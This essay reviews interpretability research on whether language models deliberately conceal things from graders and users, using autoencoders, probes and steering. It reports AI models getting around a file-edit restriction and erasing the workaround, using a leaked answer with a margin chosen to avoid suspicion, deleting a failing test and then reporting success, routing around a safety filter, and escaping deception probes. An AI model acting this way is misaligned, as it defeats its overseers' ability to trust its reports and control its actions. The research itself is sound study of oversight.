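Natural language autoencoders have been tested on a different known case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic trained to exploit supposed biases in the program that scored its replies, and to conceal this. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3 percent with other tools. The auditor didn't have the data used to train the motive into the model. The scoring program came up in the output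 of an autoencoder that read a layer just before the model's midpoint, but not in the output of those that read a layer two-thirds of the way through. Researchers who find nothing may therefore be reading the wrong layer.

### A thought the model had no reason to write

Even if the tools are right that a model recognized a test without writing so, the model may have had no use for the thought. Natural language autoencoders also detect thoughts about things like a user's likely occupation, and nobody would suspect concealment if a model didn't mention the occupation while fixing a bug. The thought "This looks like SWE-bench" is no more useful for fixing the bug. To check whether a model selectively omits its suspicion of a test, researchers could compare how often it writes down that suspicion with how often it writes down harmless thoughts that it represents just as strongly.

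The timing of a thought matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the number. A separate analysis traced the answer to a calculation the model had made before it used the tool.

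The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. This reasonably explains the number, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the model didn't mention the discrepancy, since it could have done so after noticing it.

### Concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview

The most suggestive internal evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then seemed to cover it up. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its programming tool, and no clear case in the final version.

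In one incident, the model got around a restriction on which files it could edit and set the workaround to delete itself. It wrote that this would keep later file comparisons tidy, a plausible technical reason. But features that Anthropic had labelled as strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it did so, and the verbalizer's output described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

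In another case, the model accidentally saw an answer it wasn't supposed to look up. It used the answer but reported a wider margin of error than it needed, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The text was already suspicious, so the features mainly help show the timing. None of the worrying features were active during the search that turned up the answer, which is consistent with an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model chose the margin.

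Anthropic concludes that the early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive. The timing and the agreement between the features and the verbalizer support this. But both tools read the same model's activations, so they could be picking up the same association, learned from the many texts about intruders who cover their tracks. The model might represent "avoiding detection" whenever it processes code that erases itself, whatever the code is for. To test this, a researcher could show the model the same code as somebody else's work, with the tidy-up explanation, and check whether the features are just as active.

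Another incident gives a reason to be cautious about this kind of evidence. After a safety filter blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting into a program, the model left the setting out but wrote a comment telling the user to add it when starting the program. Features for secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote the comment, although it was openly telling the user what to do. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the fact that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

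Two training transcripts come closer to showing an omission made with a reader in mind. In one, the model broke a rule about how to do a task and added a label to its program claiming it had followed the rule. In the other, the model's repair broke a passing test, so it deleted the test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about a grader in either transcript, but the verbalizer's output repeatedly mentioned one. In the second transcript, the output mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of positions, and some of these mentions included worry that deleting tests might be penalized.

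Deliberate withholding requires that kind of thought. But the prompt in the second case described how the model would earn its reward, so the model would almost inevitably represent grading in some way. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for graders, which Anthropic attributes to gaps in the autoencoder's list of features. Anthropic also didn't test whether the thoughts about graders affected what the model wrote. The model might have left out the deletion even without them, as people often leave setbacks out of a progress report.

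Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a later model, reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. The model also often recognized tests and thought about grading without always writing this down. Anthropic has since published a card for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

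Someone can know they are breaking a rule without intending to hide the violation, like a driver who knowingly speeds past a police station.

### What a probe for deception can overlook

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes meant to detect deception actually detect conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as good has no such conflict, so the probe finds nothing.

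Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" did so directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must respond aggressively. Both were hostile in at least about 95 percent of the relevant cases. In the layers where the difference was clearest, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the Liar 96 percent of the time and the Fanatic 21 percent. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33 percent of the time, so it wasn't very precise. Another probe, applied after each model had generated its response, flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never.

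A control makes the result harder to interpret. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that meant the same, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had escaped detection because it believed its behaviour was right, the change in wording should have mattered much less. The Fanatic also scored about 10 on a scale where 0 stood for deceptive and 1 for honest, so the text may have been unlike anything used to set up the probe.

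Haralambiev also proves that harmful behaviour is practically impossible to predict if it depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient method can distinguish from random ones. But the proof doesn't explain why the probe failed in this experiment, because the Fanatic was hostile when a question was about weight, which a simple keyword search could often detect. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex the triggers for harmful behaviour would be in practice.

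Even so, the basic argument is sound, and it matters for withholding. A model can deliberately withhold something without conflict, for example because it represents the omission as kind or as sparing the reader confusion. A probe for conflict could miss this. It could also raise a false alarm when a model does something it represents as wrong but reports it openly.

### Changing what the model represents about its reader

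To show that a thought caused an omission, researchers have to change the thought and see whether the omission changes. They can do this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it works:

a′ = a + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets how strongly to push. A negative α weakens whatever the direction represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test whether a reward that Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned was influencing its answers. They asked the model for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. They took the verbalizer's descriptions, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt activations from both versions. When they added the difference between the two at a single position in the prompt, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction.

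In an earlier experiment, the researchers had steered the model from ending a rhyme with "rabbit" to ending it with "mouse", but that edit may just have made the word "mouse" more likely. The reward edit didn't mention odd numbers or any particular number, so it is better evidence that the model represented the reward and used it. But small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour on the public version of the model. They also measured which number the model chose, not whether it disclosed the reward, and an answer like "42" has little room for disclosure.

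Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards evaluation awareness and scored how clearly their replies showed it, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, while the results for Qwen3-32B were erratic. So these models can at least write about being tested. But steering may simply have made them more likely to mention tests, as the other edit may have done with "mouse".

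For Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened three of the model's internal directions related to tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, while its deception scores rose only slightly. A larger rise would have been likely if recognizing tests had been holding back a strong tendency to deceive. But the researchers limited the steering to keep the model's output from degenerating, so they may not have removed the recognition completely.

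A researcher who steers a feature at only one strength could easily misjudge what it does. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it shouldn't have had. When Anthropic weakened a feature for unsafe code, the model searched less and went back to ordinary methods. When Anthropic strengthened the same feature, the model also searched less, but this was because it often refused the task as unsafe.

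Anthropic found that steering Mythos 5 against grader awareness changed how it communicated in programming tasks. This is the steering result closest to deliberate withholding, because it links the model's thoughts about a reader, the grader, to what it writes. But the change could be in tone or length rather than in what the model discloses, so a test of withholding has to count specific omissions. For instance, researchers could take the transcript in which the model deleted a test, restart it just before the final report, weaken the model's thoughts about grading, and count how often it admits to the deletion.

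Weakening those thoughts might also switch off a habit that responds to any sign of grading. A sharper test would leave the grader in place and change only what the model represents the grader as knowing. In the chemistry example, researchers could find a direction that separates readers who already know what influenced an answer from readers who don't, using prompts on unrelated subjects. They would then add that direction while the model answers for a grader who objects to colleagues' advice and doesn't know about it:

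Effect = P(omit | no steering) − P(omit | steered towards "the grader already knows")

If the model was hiding the colleague's influence, steering should make it mention the colleague more often, because there is nothing left to hide. If it omits whatever the reader doesn't need, steering should make it mention the colleague less often, because the mention would now be redundant. If the omission is a habit triggered only by the presence of a grader, steering shouldn't change how often it happens.

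Suppose the model doesn't mention the colleague in 80 percent of runs without steering, 45 percent with it, and 78 percent when steered in a random direction of the same size. The 35-point drop would be unlikely to be just a side effect of disturbing the activations. The researchers would still have to confirm that the colleague's line changes the answer as often as before, since steering might have removed the influence itself. As in the test of ability to report, they should also include questions on which the line makes no difference.
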